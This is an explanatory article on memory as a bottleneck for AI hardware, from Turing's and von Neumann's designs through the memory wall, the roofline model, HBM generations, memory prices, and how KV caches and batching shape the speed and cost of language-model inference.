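# Memory and storage as a limit on reaching human-level AI

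## Why might memory limit a thinking machine more than calculation does?

A computer holds data in memory and does arithmetic on it in a processor. An artificial intelligence (AI) system must store what it has learned and move it to the processor fast enough to use it. For several decades, engineers have sped up arithmetic more than memory. Some researchers therefore argue that memory, more than calculation, limits progress towards human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the range of intellectual work people do.

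The idea that memory limits a thinking machine more than calculation does is older than the term "artificial intelligence". The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected that by about 2000 a computer with storage for about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) could do well in his imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. He doubted that the machine would need to be faster than those of his day, whose parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. When critics complained that machines showed little variety of behaviour, he replied that this just meant they had little storage. Turing also thought that the hard part would be the programming, and he was right. Ordinary desktop computers had about 125 megabytes of working memory by 2000, but none could play the game as he had described. A machine may still need far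 more storage than he guessed, and it may need to read that storage much faster.

### Capacity, bandwidth and latency

Capacity is how much data a memory can hold, in bytes. Bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between the memory and the arithmetic units, and latency is the delay between asking for data and receiving it. A memory can be good on one measure and poor on another. A flash card that delivers 4 gigabytes (GB) per second takes a quarter of a second to transfer one gigabyte, while a stack of the fast memory in AI chips takes less than a thousandth of a second. Latency matters most when each read depends on the result of the one before. A million such reads take a tenth of a second at 100 nanoseconds each, but ten seconds or more from flash, however high the bandwidth.

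Ideally, a computer's memory would be both very large and instantly accessible. In 1946, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann concluded in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* that no physical device could offer both. They wrote that they were "forced to recognize" a hierarchy of memories, each larger but slower than the last. They planned a fast memory that would hold about 4,000 numbers of 40 binary digits each, roughly 20 kilobytes, and magnetic wire to store everything else.

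Designers still build computers this way. SRAM, at the top, sits on the processor chip and takes less than a nanosecond to access, according to Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*. It takes up a lot of chip area per bit, so computers have little of it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the next level, consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside the processor. Ordinary DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, uses the same kind of storage cell but connects through a much narrower path. Flash, at the bottom, keeps data without power and packs it densely, but it is slow to read, and repeated writing wears it out. The table rounds the approximate figures that *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives for the three lower levels.

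| Level | Typical size | Bandwidth | Latency | Rough price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | megabytes to hundreds of megabytes per chip | highest | under 1 nanosecond | highest; comes only as part of a chip |
| HBM (newest generation, HBM4) | about 48 GB per stack | 1,600 to 2,000 GB/s per stack | 10 to 100 nanoseconds | $24 to $44 (forecast for 2027) |
| Ordinary DRAM (DDR5) | 64 GB per module | about 50 GB/s per module | 10 to 100 nanoseconds | about $10 (2026) |
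| Flash | about 4,000 GB per card | about 4 GB/s per card | tens of thousands of nanoseconds | lowest |

HBM and ordinary DRAM have about the same latency. Buyers pay for HBM because of its bandwidth, since one stack provides about thirty times as much as one DRAM module.

The prices reflect an unusual market at one point in time. The HBM figure is converted from a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit by the market-research firm TrendForce, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The figure for ordinary DRAM comes from Creative Strategies' *Memory’s $200B Inflection*, which also found that scarcity had pushed ordinary DRAM close to the price of HBM3E, the previous generation of HBM. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported forecasts that prices would rise further in the last quarter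 of 2026, by 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20% for flash.

Cerebras and Groq tried to skip the lower levels of memory by building large chips to keep everything in SRAM. Language models soon outgrew these chips, Ma and Patterson write, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

### The bottleneck and the wall

Burks and his colleagues also gave the machine separate "organs" for memory and arithmetic, and they put instructions and data in the same memory. Most computers still follow this plan, known as the von Neumann architecture. Its great advantage is that a new task needs only a new program. Its drawback is that instructions and data have to travel between the two organs. To add two numbers, the processor has to fetch the instruction and the numbers from memory, then send back the result.

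John Backus of IBM, who created the programming language Fortran, called the link between processor and memory the "von Neumann bottleneck" in a 1977 lecture quoted in Wordyard's *Backus liberated* (2007). *Function-level computing* (Backus, 1982) explains that the contents of a huge store must pass through this link one word at a time and then back again. Backus cared less about hardware speed than about programming languages, which he thought had inherited the same word-at-a-time approach. Modern links carry many words at once, but moving data still takes time and energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts one 64-bit read from DRAM at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Those figures describe a fairly old generation of chips, though Patel and Singh hold that the gap has not closed as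 chips have shrunk.

The phrase "memory wall" comes from a short note by two computer scientists at the University of Virginia. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, started from the cache, a small SRAM that keeps copies of data the processor has used recently. If the processor finds what it needs in the cache with probability p, the average time for one access is

t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

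where t_c is the access time of the cache and t_m that of DRAM. Suppose the cache keeps pace with the processor, so that t_c stays at one processor cycle. DRAM improves more slowly, so t_m, counted in cycles, keeps growing. Even a perfect cache cannot hold data that the program has never touched before, so p never quite reaches 1 and the second term eventually takes over. Wulf and McKee took it that at least one instruction in five refers to memory. Once the average access takes more than five instruction times, memory alone determines how long the program runs, and a faster processor does not finish any sooner.

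They then assume a miss rate of 1%, DRAM that starts out four times slower than the cache, and yearly gains of 7% for DRAM and 80% for processors. By 2005, a DRAM access would take about 725 cycles. Since one access in a hundred goes to DRAM, the average access would take 8.25 cycles, well above the threshold of five. By 2010, the average would be 98.8 cycles.

Wulf and McKee wrote that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts of a halt in computer performance, and it was wrong for computing in general. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) attributed this to caches, which had grown from kilobytes to megabytes and gained three levels. Processor clock speeds had also stalled by then, so the 80% growth rate did not last. Anton Ertl made a deeper objection in TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy*. He pointed out that the number of unavoidable misses depends on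 how much memory a program touches and hardly at all on how many instructions it executes, so a fixed miss rate makes no sense. A program that works for a long time on a small amount of data seldom waits for DRAM, so in Ertl's view only some programs will ever hit the wall.

He was right about that, and for AI the matter then turns on how often a program reuses each piece of data it fetches.

### The roofline rule

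Arithmetic intensity measures this reuse. It is the number of operations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, who preferred the name "operational intensity", used it to set an upper bound on the speed of any program on any chip:

achieved speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractions) per second. On a graph of speed against intensity, the bound looks like a roof, with a slope on the left, where bandwidth sets the limit, and a flat part on the right, where arithmetic does. The corner between them marks the lowest intensity at which a program can reach the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Williams and colleagues put that corner at 1.0 operation per byte for one AMD processor of the 2000s and at 4.4 for its successor.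 The newer chip had over four times the peak arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth, so a program with an intensity of 1 gained no speed from it.

An illustrative AI chip has 288 GB of HBM, 16 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth and a peak of 10^16 operations per second. To reach that peak, a program must do at least 10^16 ÷ (1.6 × 10^13), or 625, operations per byte moved. A program that does 2 operations per byte reaches 3.2 × 10^13 operations per second, about 0.3% of the peak. Doubling the bandwidth would double that speed, but doubling the number of arithmetic units would not change it.

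The illustrative chip is a round-number version of real ones. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, lists its Rubin processor at 288 GB and 19.2 TB/s, with a peak of 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10^15 on 16-bit numbers, or about 910 and 210 operations per byte. The gap from the AMD chips is partly due to AI's use of smaller numbers, since an 8-bit number takes up one byte and the AMD figures assumed eight bytes per number. Per number fetched, the requirement rose from about 35 operations on the newer AMD chip to 625 on the illustrative one, which is still a large increase but smaller than the raw figures suggest.

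### What a language model keeps in memory

Large language models, the best-known AI systems of the 2020s, read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A model stores what it learned in training as numbers called weights, or parameters. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 140 GB. To write one token, a model of the plain design must read all of its weights and use each in one multiplication and one addition. At one byte per weight, that is 2 operations per byte, far down the slope of the roof, where memory bandwidth limits speed. A cache doesn't solve this, because the weights take up far too much space to stay in SRAM until they are needed for the next token. Latency matters less, because the chip uses the weights in a fixed order and can request them ahead of time.

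The model also keeps a record of the tokens it has read or written, called the KV cache after the "keys" and "values" it contains. It rereads this cache for every new token. Patel and Singh calculate that for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the cache takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at about 128,000.

Companies serve requests in batches so that the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to every request in the batch. The arithmetic intensity of that step rises with the number of requests, but each request needs its own KV cache. The illustrative chip could hold the 140 GB of weights and three of the long KV caches, with no room for a fourth. Too little memory capacity can therefore waste bandwidth by keeping batches small.

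### Human-level at what, and limited in what sense?

How much memory a human-level machine needs depends on the standard it has to meet, and sources differ on that standard. Turing used two in the same paper. In the imitation game, the machine succeeds if an average questioner has no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Turing's estimate of 10^9 binary digits of storage applied only to this game. At the end of the paper, he hoped that machines would "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". A five-minute conversation produces little to remember, whereas a person who does a job for a year has to retain a good deal of what happened during it. Definitions can also include speed and price. A machine that matches an engineer's work but takes ten years over each drawing meets some definitions of human-level AI and fails others.

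The word "limit" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that memory makes AI slower or more expensive, caps how capable AI can become, or delays the arrival of human-level AI. People often cite evidence for one of these claims to support another.

The claim about cost has the firmest support because it follows from the roofline rule for any program of low intensity, and it shows up in company budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Some of this spending reflects a shortage and could fall when the shortage ends.

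Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that each time the memory of a single chip grew, researchers designed new models to fill it. This pattern suggests that memory shapes what most researchers try. The claim that memory caps capability is much stronger, and the pattern does not show that bigger models were out of reach. Gholami and colleagues mention large companies whose dedicated teams spread models over many chips. One NVIDIA rack links 72 Rubin processors with a total of 20.7 TB of HBM. Memory would be a true ceiling only if a human-level system needed more capacity or bandwidth than anyone could build and pay for by linking chips together.

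The International Energy Agency, cited by Patel and Singh, expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that began in 2025 to last at least until the end of 2027. Such a shortage delays human-level AI only if it holds back work that would have gone ahead had memory been plentiful. If developers run short of ideas, training data or electricity first, more memory would not make human-level AI arrive sooner. High memory prices could delay it by years, even without limiting what AI can eventually do, if they meant fewer experiments and smaller models for the same money.

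## How far has memory fallen behind arithmetic?

Over about twenty years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 60,000-fold, while DRAM bandwidth grew about 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips about 30-fold. The ratio of arithmetic speed to DRAM bandwidth, which the roofline rule depends on, rose about 600-fold. Gholami and colleagues obtained these figures by fitting trend lines to successive generations of processors, memories and links. The fitted rates are 3.0 times every two years for arithmetic, 1.6 times for DRAM bandwidth and 1.4 times for links. The arithmetic line starts from the R10000, the 1990s system used to report how much computing it took to train LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. Latency has been even harder to improve than bandwidth.

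Ma and Patterson report a much smaller gap. They looked only at NVIDIA's chips and found that, from 2012 to 2022, the speed of arithmetic on 64-bit numbers grew 80-fold and memory bandwidth grew 17-fold, or about 2.4 times and 1.8 times every two years. The ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth rose less than fivefold in the decade, whereas the trends of Gholami and colleagues imply a rise of about 23-fold.

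### Number formats and the size of the gap

Much of the disagreement comes from how many bits are used to store each number. Ma and Patterson kept to one number format. Gholami and colleagues did not tie their arithmetic curve to a single format, and AI hardware has moved to formats with fewer and fewer bits. They report that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic alone increased speed more than tenfold. Removing a factor of ten reduces their 600-fold rise in the ratio to 60-fold over two decades, or roughly eightfold per decade.

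Narrower numbers also take up fewer bytes, so a ratio of operations to bytes overstates the gap. Memory doesn't always gain as much from them as arithmetic does, though. NVIDIA's Rubin chip does over four times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but its memory can deliver only twice as many 8-bit numbers per second.

The 64-bit count has the opposite weakness, since AI systems seldom use numbers that wide. Sixteen-bit arithmetic is a better guide. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, from the research group Epoch AI, put its growth at 36% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that bandwidth doubled about every four years across 47 chips, with a plausible range of three to five years. At these rates, arithmetic pulls ahead of bandwidth by a factor of about 3.7 per decade.

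Micron estimated at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that computing performance grows about threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth less than twofold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. Micron, a large memory maker, gains when customers worry about this gap, but its figures are close to the trend that Gholami and colleagues had already fitted. The table converts all four estimates to growth over ten years.

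| Estimate | Arithmetic counted | Growth in arithmetic | Growth in bandwidth | Growth in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | server hardware, no fixed format | about 240-fold | about 10-fold | about 23-fold |
| Micron, in Tom's Hardware | computing performance, format not given | about 240-fold | under 32-fold | over 7-fold |
| Ma and Patterson | NVIDIA chips, 64-bit | 80-fold | 17-fold | 4.7-fold |
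| Rahman; Epoch AI for bandwidth | AI chips, 16-bit | about 21-fold | about 5.7-fold | about 3.7-fold |

All four agree on the direction, but the size of the gap depends mostly on how much of the arithmetic speedup from using numbers with fewer bits and from tensor cores, NVIDIA's name for circuits that only multiply blocks of numbers, is counted. In the introduction to its hardware database, Epoch AI put the growth in operations per second at only about 20% a year before counting those two improvements. Bandwidth that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, so without them arithmetic and bandwidth have grown at nearly the same rate.

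The gap is still real for AI, because language models do use low-precision numbers and tensor cores, but it is partly a design choice. Gholami and colleagues point out that designers of AI chips often removed caches to make room for more arithmetic. Ordinary server processors kept their caches and do much better on programs limited by memory bandwidth, although their peak speed is about a tenth of an AI chip's. A designer could give up some peak arithmetic speed for a better balance between arithmetic and memory.

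Gholami and colleagues tested how the ratio affects running time by running two kinds of language model on an Intel server processor, one request at a time. BERT reads a whole text at once, while GPT-2 writes one token after another. BERT-Base and GPT-2 are nearly the same size and need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length because it had to fetch its weights again for each token. Serving many requests together would have narrowed the difference.

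### Six generations of high-bandwidth memory

Chip designers have responded to the gap mainly with HBM. Ma and Patterson list the highest specification of each generation, including the number of DRAM dies (single pieces of silicon) in a stack:

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack | DRAM dies per stack | Capacity per stack | NVIDIA chip and its stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 | 4 GB | none |
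| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 | 8 GB | V100, 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 12 | 24 GB | A100, 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 12 | 24 GB | H100, 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 16 | 48 GB | B100, 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | 64 GB | Rubin, 8 |

An HBM stack's bandwidth is the number of its data pins times the speed of each pin. The first HBM had 1,024 pins at 1 gigabit per second, for a total of 128 gigabytes per second. Every gain up to HBM3E came from faster pins, which reached 9.8 gigabits per second. HBM4's pins are slower, at 8 gigabits per second, but it has twice as many.

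Between 2013 and 2026, bandwidth and capacity per stack both grew 16-fold, or about 1.5 times every two years. That is slower than every arithmetic trend except Epoch AI's figure for raw operations. Bandwidth per processor grew faster because designers also added stacks. At the speeds in the table, a V100's four stacks provide 1.2 TB/s and a Rubin's eight provide 16.4 TB/s. Doubling the number of stacks accounts for a factor of two in that 13-fold increase.

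Real products can be above or below these maximum figures. Rubin's listed bandwidth works out to 2,400 GB/s per stack, faster than the table's rate for HBM4, but its capacity is only 36 GB per stack, little more than half the maximum. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a later version, Rubin Ultra, is due to have 1,024 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the A100.

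### Why bandwidth is hard to add

One obstacle is that arithmetic units fill the area of a chip, while the wires to memory leave from its edge, which engineers call the shoreline. Doubling a chip's width and height makes room for four times as many arithmetic units but only doubles the length of the edge. Patel and colleagues explain that HBM stacks take up two sides of a typical AI chip, while the other two carry the links to other chips and the rest of the system. A designer who wants more memory bandwidth therefore has to fit more wires into each millimetre of edge or take space from the links.

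An HBM3E stack already needs more than a thousand wires to reach the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board. Manufacturers therefore mount the processor and its memory on an extra layer, called an interposer, which can carry wiring this dense. The stacks must also sit right next to the processor, because longer wires would add delay and use more energy.

With so little room along the edge, extra capacity has to come from taller stacks or denser dies, and stacks are already close to a height limit. Patel and colleagues put the old standard at 720 micrometres, which 12 layers of DRAM nearly fill. The standards body JEDEC raised it to 775 micrometres to make room for 16. A standard silicon wafer is also 775 micrometres thick, and the memory has to be level with the processor beside it, so raising the limit again would require changing the processor or its mounting. Thinner dies would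 fit more layers into the same height, but they warp and break more easily.

Each layer adds another chance of failure. Patel and colleagues give the example of a step that succeeds 99% of the time for each layer, which would leave about 92% of 8-layer stacks working. At the same rate, about 85% of 16-layer stacks would work. They add that real losses are worse, because small flaws that are harmless in a short stack can add up in a tall one.

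Most of the growth in memory capacity used to come from denser dies, but die density now grows more slowly. The largest DRAM dies quadrupled in capacity every three to six years until 8-gigabit dies appeared in 2014. Ma and Patterson expect the next quadrupling to take more than ten years. HBM makers therefore need more dies to reach a given capacity than they would have needed at the old pace.

Energy limits bandwidth too. Ma and Patterson list a current DDR5 module at 12 watts for 51 GB/s, or about 1,900 picojoules per 64 bits. This is still within the range Patel and Singh gave for older chips. An HBM4 stack uses 40 watts for 1,638 GB/s, or about 200 picojoules per 64 bits.

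HBM has therefore cut the energy needed to move data by about nine-tenths, mostly through shorter and slower connections, but moving data still takes more than the few picojoules of an arithmetic operation. At HBM4's energy per bit, the illustrative chip's 16 TB/s would take about 390 watts for memory alone. Doubling the bandwidth at the same efficiency would add another 390 watts, and DRAM tolerates heat badly.

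### What the extra bandwidth costs

HBM also needs much more silicon than ordinary DRAM. Raghu Sreeramaneni, who designs HBM at Micron, said at Hot Chips that HBM3E takes about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity, and that the ratio grows with each generation.

HBM needs the extra area because of how it reaches its speed. A DRAM die is divided into banks that can work at the same time, and an HBM4 die has 256 of them where a DDR5 die has 32. All those banks need their own data paths and power supply. The vertical wires that connect each layer of the stack to the base take up more area. Patel and colleagues found that DDR4 from the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM3 holds only 0.16.

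One HBM3E die can deliver 256 GB/s, compared with about 8 GB/s for a DDR5 die, Tom's Hardware reported. That is 32 times the bandwidth for three times the silicon, which is worthwhile for a program that spends its time waiting for data. As a result, memory already makes up most of the silicon in an AI processor, with HBM accounting for around 90% in a package with two graphics processors. Memory still lags behind arithmetic even though designers devote far more silicon to it.

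Ordinary DRAM got cheaper for most of its history. In John McCallum's price list, which Ma and Patterson reproduce, one byte of transistor memory cost $392 in 1957, or about $411 billion per gigabyte. By early 1987, a gigabyte's worth of memory boards cost about $176,000. Between 2022 and 2025, the price of DDR4, the generation before DDR5, fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth.

The price of HBM, by contrast, rose by a factor of 1.35 on both measures from 2023 to 2025. Ma and Patterson attribute the increase to the difficulty of making denser dies and stacking more of them. Their HBM prices come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the latest ones were presumably forecasts.

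Ordinary DRAM prices then stopped falling and began to rise. Tom's Hardware reported that contract prices rose by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58 to 63% in the second and 13 to 18% in the third. Together they more than tripled the price within nine months, during a shortage caused by AI demand. Ma and Patterson expect the prices of HBM and ordinary DRAM to diverge again in the long run. They attribute HBM's rising price to the difficulty of making taller stacks, which will remain after the shortage.

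### Total bandwidth has grown much faster

The figures so far describe single chips or stacks, but the combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown far faster. AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total bandwidth of about 70 million TB/s, which Epoch AI estimates has grown 4.1-fold a year. That is about 17-fold every two years, compared with the 1.6-fold that Gholami and colleagues found for DRAM.

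Epoch AI calculated this total by multiplying the number of chips that five large designers shipped each quarter by the bandwidth of each type of chip. NVIDIA's Hopper generation was the hardest to estimate because the company reports H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has faster and larger memory. Epoch AI modelled the shift from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve fitted to six pieces of public information, such as reports on when H200 production began. Other choices, such as which version of a chip to count, make little difference, giving totals of 68 to 75 million TB/s and growth of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. The total leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq and includes chips not yet installed.

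Total memory bandwidth can grow quickly even while each chip's bandwidth falls further behind its arithmetic, because customers buy many more chips. Suppose that over two years a new chip's arithmetic speed triples and its bandwidth grows 1.6-fold, while the number of chips rises tenfold. Total bandwidth then grows 16-fold, or fourfold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. Total arithmetic speed grows 30-fold, so each byte per second of bandwidth has to supply data for nearly twice as many operations per second.

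In this example, total arithmetic would grow about 5.5-fold a year. But Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown only about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, more slowly than bandwidth. Buying more chips can't explain why bandwidth grew faster, because each extra chip adds to both totals. If the estimates for capacity and bandwidth cover the same period, the average AI chip gained bandwidth faster than arithmetic in these years, the reverse of the long-term trend.

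Recent products make this plausible. Patel and colleagues list a memory bandwidth of 3 TB/s for the H100 and 8 TB/s for its successor, the GB200, partly because the number of memory stacks rose from five to eight. Epoch AI also measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, which probably leaves out some of the speed that newer chips gain by using numbers with very few bits. A few years of extra stacks don't overturn a twenty-year trend, especially since chip edges have limited room for more, but they do show that the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic can improve when manufacturers are willing to pay for memory.

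Raw arithmetic has also become a poorer measure of how much work AI chips can do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Its index accounts for memory and links as well as arithmetic. Capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

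Growth from buying more chips costs money, however, and it has slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity manufacturers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Ten times as many chips can serve roughly ten times as many users, but no user's answer arrives sooner unless several chips share the work on it. Sharing the work depends on the links between chips, which improved even more slowly than memory in the trends that Gholami and colleagues fitted.

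## How does memory limit a model while it runs?

A trained language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt, which is all the text the user has supplied. In decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time. Both phases use the same weights and can run on the same chip, but the speed of prefill is usually limited by arithmetic and the speed of decoding by memory.

In prefill, the whole prompt is available at once, so the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. For a model with 100 billion one-byte weights on the illustrative chip, a 30,000-token prompt needs about 6 × 10^15 operations on the weights, which takes 0.6 seconds at peak speed. Fetching the weights takes only about 6 milliseconds.

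During decoding, a model generates tokens one at a time because each token depends on those before it. For each new token, the chip works through the model's layers in order. In each layer, it reads the layer's weights and the stored keys and values for all earlier tokens, then does the arithmetic to combine them with the newest token. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, and the process repeats. Writing 30,000 tokens this way takes more than three minutes.

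Reiner Pope and colleagues at Google measured both phases in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), using a model with 540 billion weights. Their system reached 76% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed when it processed prompts in large batches. When it decoded in small batches, it took 29 milliseconds per token, a rate of about 34 tokens per second.

The difference also appears in prices. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explained a similar gap in *Inference economics of language models* (2025). In his model, a well-run service handling short texts uses about 17% of its chips' arithmetic capacity during decoding. He expected it to use at least 50% during prefill, so input tokens should cost about a third as much as output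 tokens. OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o matched that ratio.

### How many users can share a chip?

Users in a batch share each reading of the weights but not their KV caches. Let W be the size of the weights in bytes, K the size of one user's KV cache, and B the number of users in the batch. If reading memory is the slowest part of the work, then

time per step = (W + B × K) / bandwidth

*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this as the shortest possible time for a decoding step with a small batch. Suppose that W is 100 GB and K is 5 GB. That cache size is realistic for a long document, since the textbook gives 5.3 GB for about 32,000 tokens in Llama 3 70B, with one byte per stored number. The illustrative chip then performs as follows, counting only arithmetic on the weights.

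| Users | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 GB | 6.6 ms | 152 | 152 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 115 GB | 7.2 ms | 139 | 417 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 200 GB | 12.5 ms | 80 | 1,600 | 3.2% |
| 37 | 285 GB | 17.8 ms | 56 | 2,077 | 4.2% |

Going from one user to twenty roughly halves each user's speed and raises total output more than tenfold. Beyond twenty users the gains shrink, because the caches already account for half of the data read. The chip must read one 5 GB cache for every token at any batch size, so total output can never exceed bandwidth divided by cache size, or 3,200 tokens per second. The weights leave 188 GB of memory free, enough for 37 caches, so the chip runs out of memory before output reaches that ceiling.

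Even then, about 96% of the arithmetic capacity goes unused. Keeping the arithmetic units busy takes 625 operations per byte of weights, and each user adds two. It would therefore take about 313 users, whose caches would fill almost 1.6 TB.

Real systems do somewhat worse than the formula predicts. Erdil assumes chips sustain 75% of their rated bandwidth, which would reduce the single user's 152 tokens per second to 114. Sharing also saves less in practice than perfect sharing would. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost per token fell 2.6-fold as the number of simultaneous requests rose sixfold, from 8 to 48.

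The illustrative chip needs 18 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, and no step reads anything twice, so even a full chip gives each user about 56 tokens per second. Pope, who now runs the chip start-up MatX, explains in Dwarkesh's *Reiner Pope*, a filmed lecture, that this read time has stayed near 20 milliseconds for many generations of HBM. Extra capacity without extra bandwidth helps only if users accept fewer than 56 tokens per second. With 600 GB, the chip could serve 100 users at 27 tokens per second each, and its total output would rise by 28%. Similarly, Erdil says unlimited memory capacity would not make NVIDIA's H100 any cheaper to run above about 41 tokens per second. So when the weights fit, more capacity mainly helps cheap, slow service, because bandwidth limits fast service.

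### Long texts, long reasoning and mixtures of experts

The KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. In each layer, a model compares tokens through several parallel "heads", and the cache holds one key and one value per token for each head that stores them. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 heads that store keys and values, and each key or value is 128 numbers. At one byte per number, the cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128, or about 164,000 bytes per token.

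Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a maximum context of one million tokens for that model. A text of that length would need a 164 GB cache in a model built like Llama 3 70B. The illustrative chip could hold the weights and only one such cache, so it would serve a single user, at about 61 tokens per second.

Larger batches don't help with reading the cache, because Erdil shows that the arithmetic intensity of this step depends almost entirely on how many heads use each stored key and value. In Llama 3 70B that number is 8, which gives about 16 operations per byte, far below the 625 that the chip needs. He concludes that leading open models with a conventional cache are always limited by memory bandwidth when texts are long. DeepSeek-V3 instead compresses its cache, which takes extra arithmetic, and arithmetic can become its limit at around 10,000 tokens.

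Erdil calculates this cost for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights. At 100,000 tokens, each user's cache is 36 GB, so with more than seven users the chips spend longer reading caches than the 244 GB of weights. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 needs about a sixth as much cache per token.

Pope blames memory bandwidth for keeping most models' contexts at around 100,000 to 200,000 tokens for a year or two, and he sees no good way to go far beyond that. But Fable has a context of a million tokens, which suggests that the limit is more a matter of price. Google, for example, charges 50% more for Gemini 3.1 when a text exceeds 200,000 tokens.

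Reasoning models add to the load because they write out long reasoning before they answer. Each token of this reasoning needs its own decoding step and makes the cache larger for all the steps that follow. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2026) write in *TileLens* that this is why decoding now accounts for most of the waiting time. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 at its highest setting writes 103 tokens per second but takes 231 seconds to begin its answer. If the model spends that time reasoning at the same speed, it writes about 24,000 tokens before the user sees the first word.

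Mixture of experts saves arithmetic without saving much memory. Each token uses only a few of the model's many blocks of weights, or experts, but the memory has to hold all of them. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 1.34 TB at two bytes each, as Lin, Guo and Lin (2026) note in *DAK*, although the model uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Different users' tokens also need different experts. If each token uses one expert in s, chosen at random, the expected share of experts that a batch of B users needs is

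1 − (1 − 1/s)^B

With s = 8, a single user needs an eighth of the experts, 8 users together need 66% of them, and 32 users need 99%. With 32 users, the chip reads nearly all the experts at each step, but each expert serves only about four users. To serve as many users per read as a plain model, the provider needs a batch about eight times as large.

Pope's rule of thumb for the batch size is about 300 users multiplied by the ratio of total weights to weights in use. He uses a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek, which gives about 2,400 users. The weight counts he quotes for DeepSeek-V3 in the same lecture imply a ratio of about 19, which would give about 5,700. Including the caches, which his rule leaves out, would raise the number further.

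### What does speed cost?

A provider can speed up one user's answer by spreading the model over more chips. N chips that each hold an equal share of the weights can read them all in 1/N of the time. But the chips must also combine their partial results about four times per layer, and every exchange causes a delay, even if it carries little data. Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges per token. At 6.8 microseconds each, the minimum that Erdil assumes, they would add 2.2 milliseconds to every token and limit the model to about 460 tokens per second, regardless of memory bandwidth.

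Erdil's 2025 model combines these delays with the time for arithmetic, reading memory and sending data between chips. It searches through batch sizes and numbers of chips for the fastest service at each price. In a simplified version for short texts, the maximum speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth and falls with the square root of the number of weights, so doubling the bandwidth raises this speed by only about 26%.

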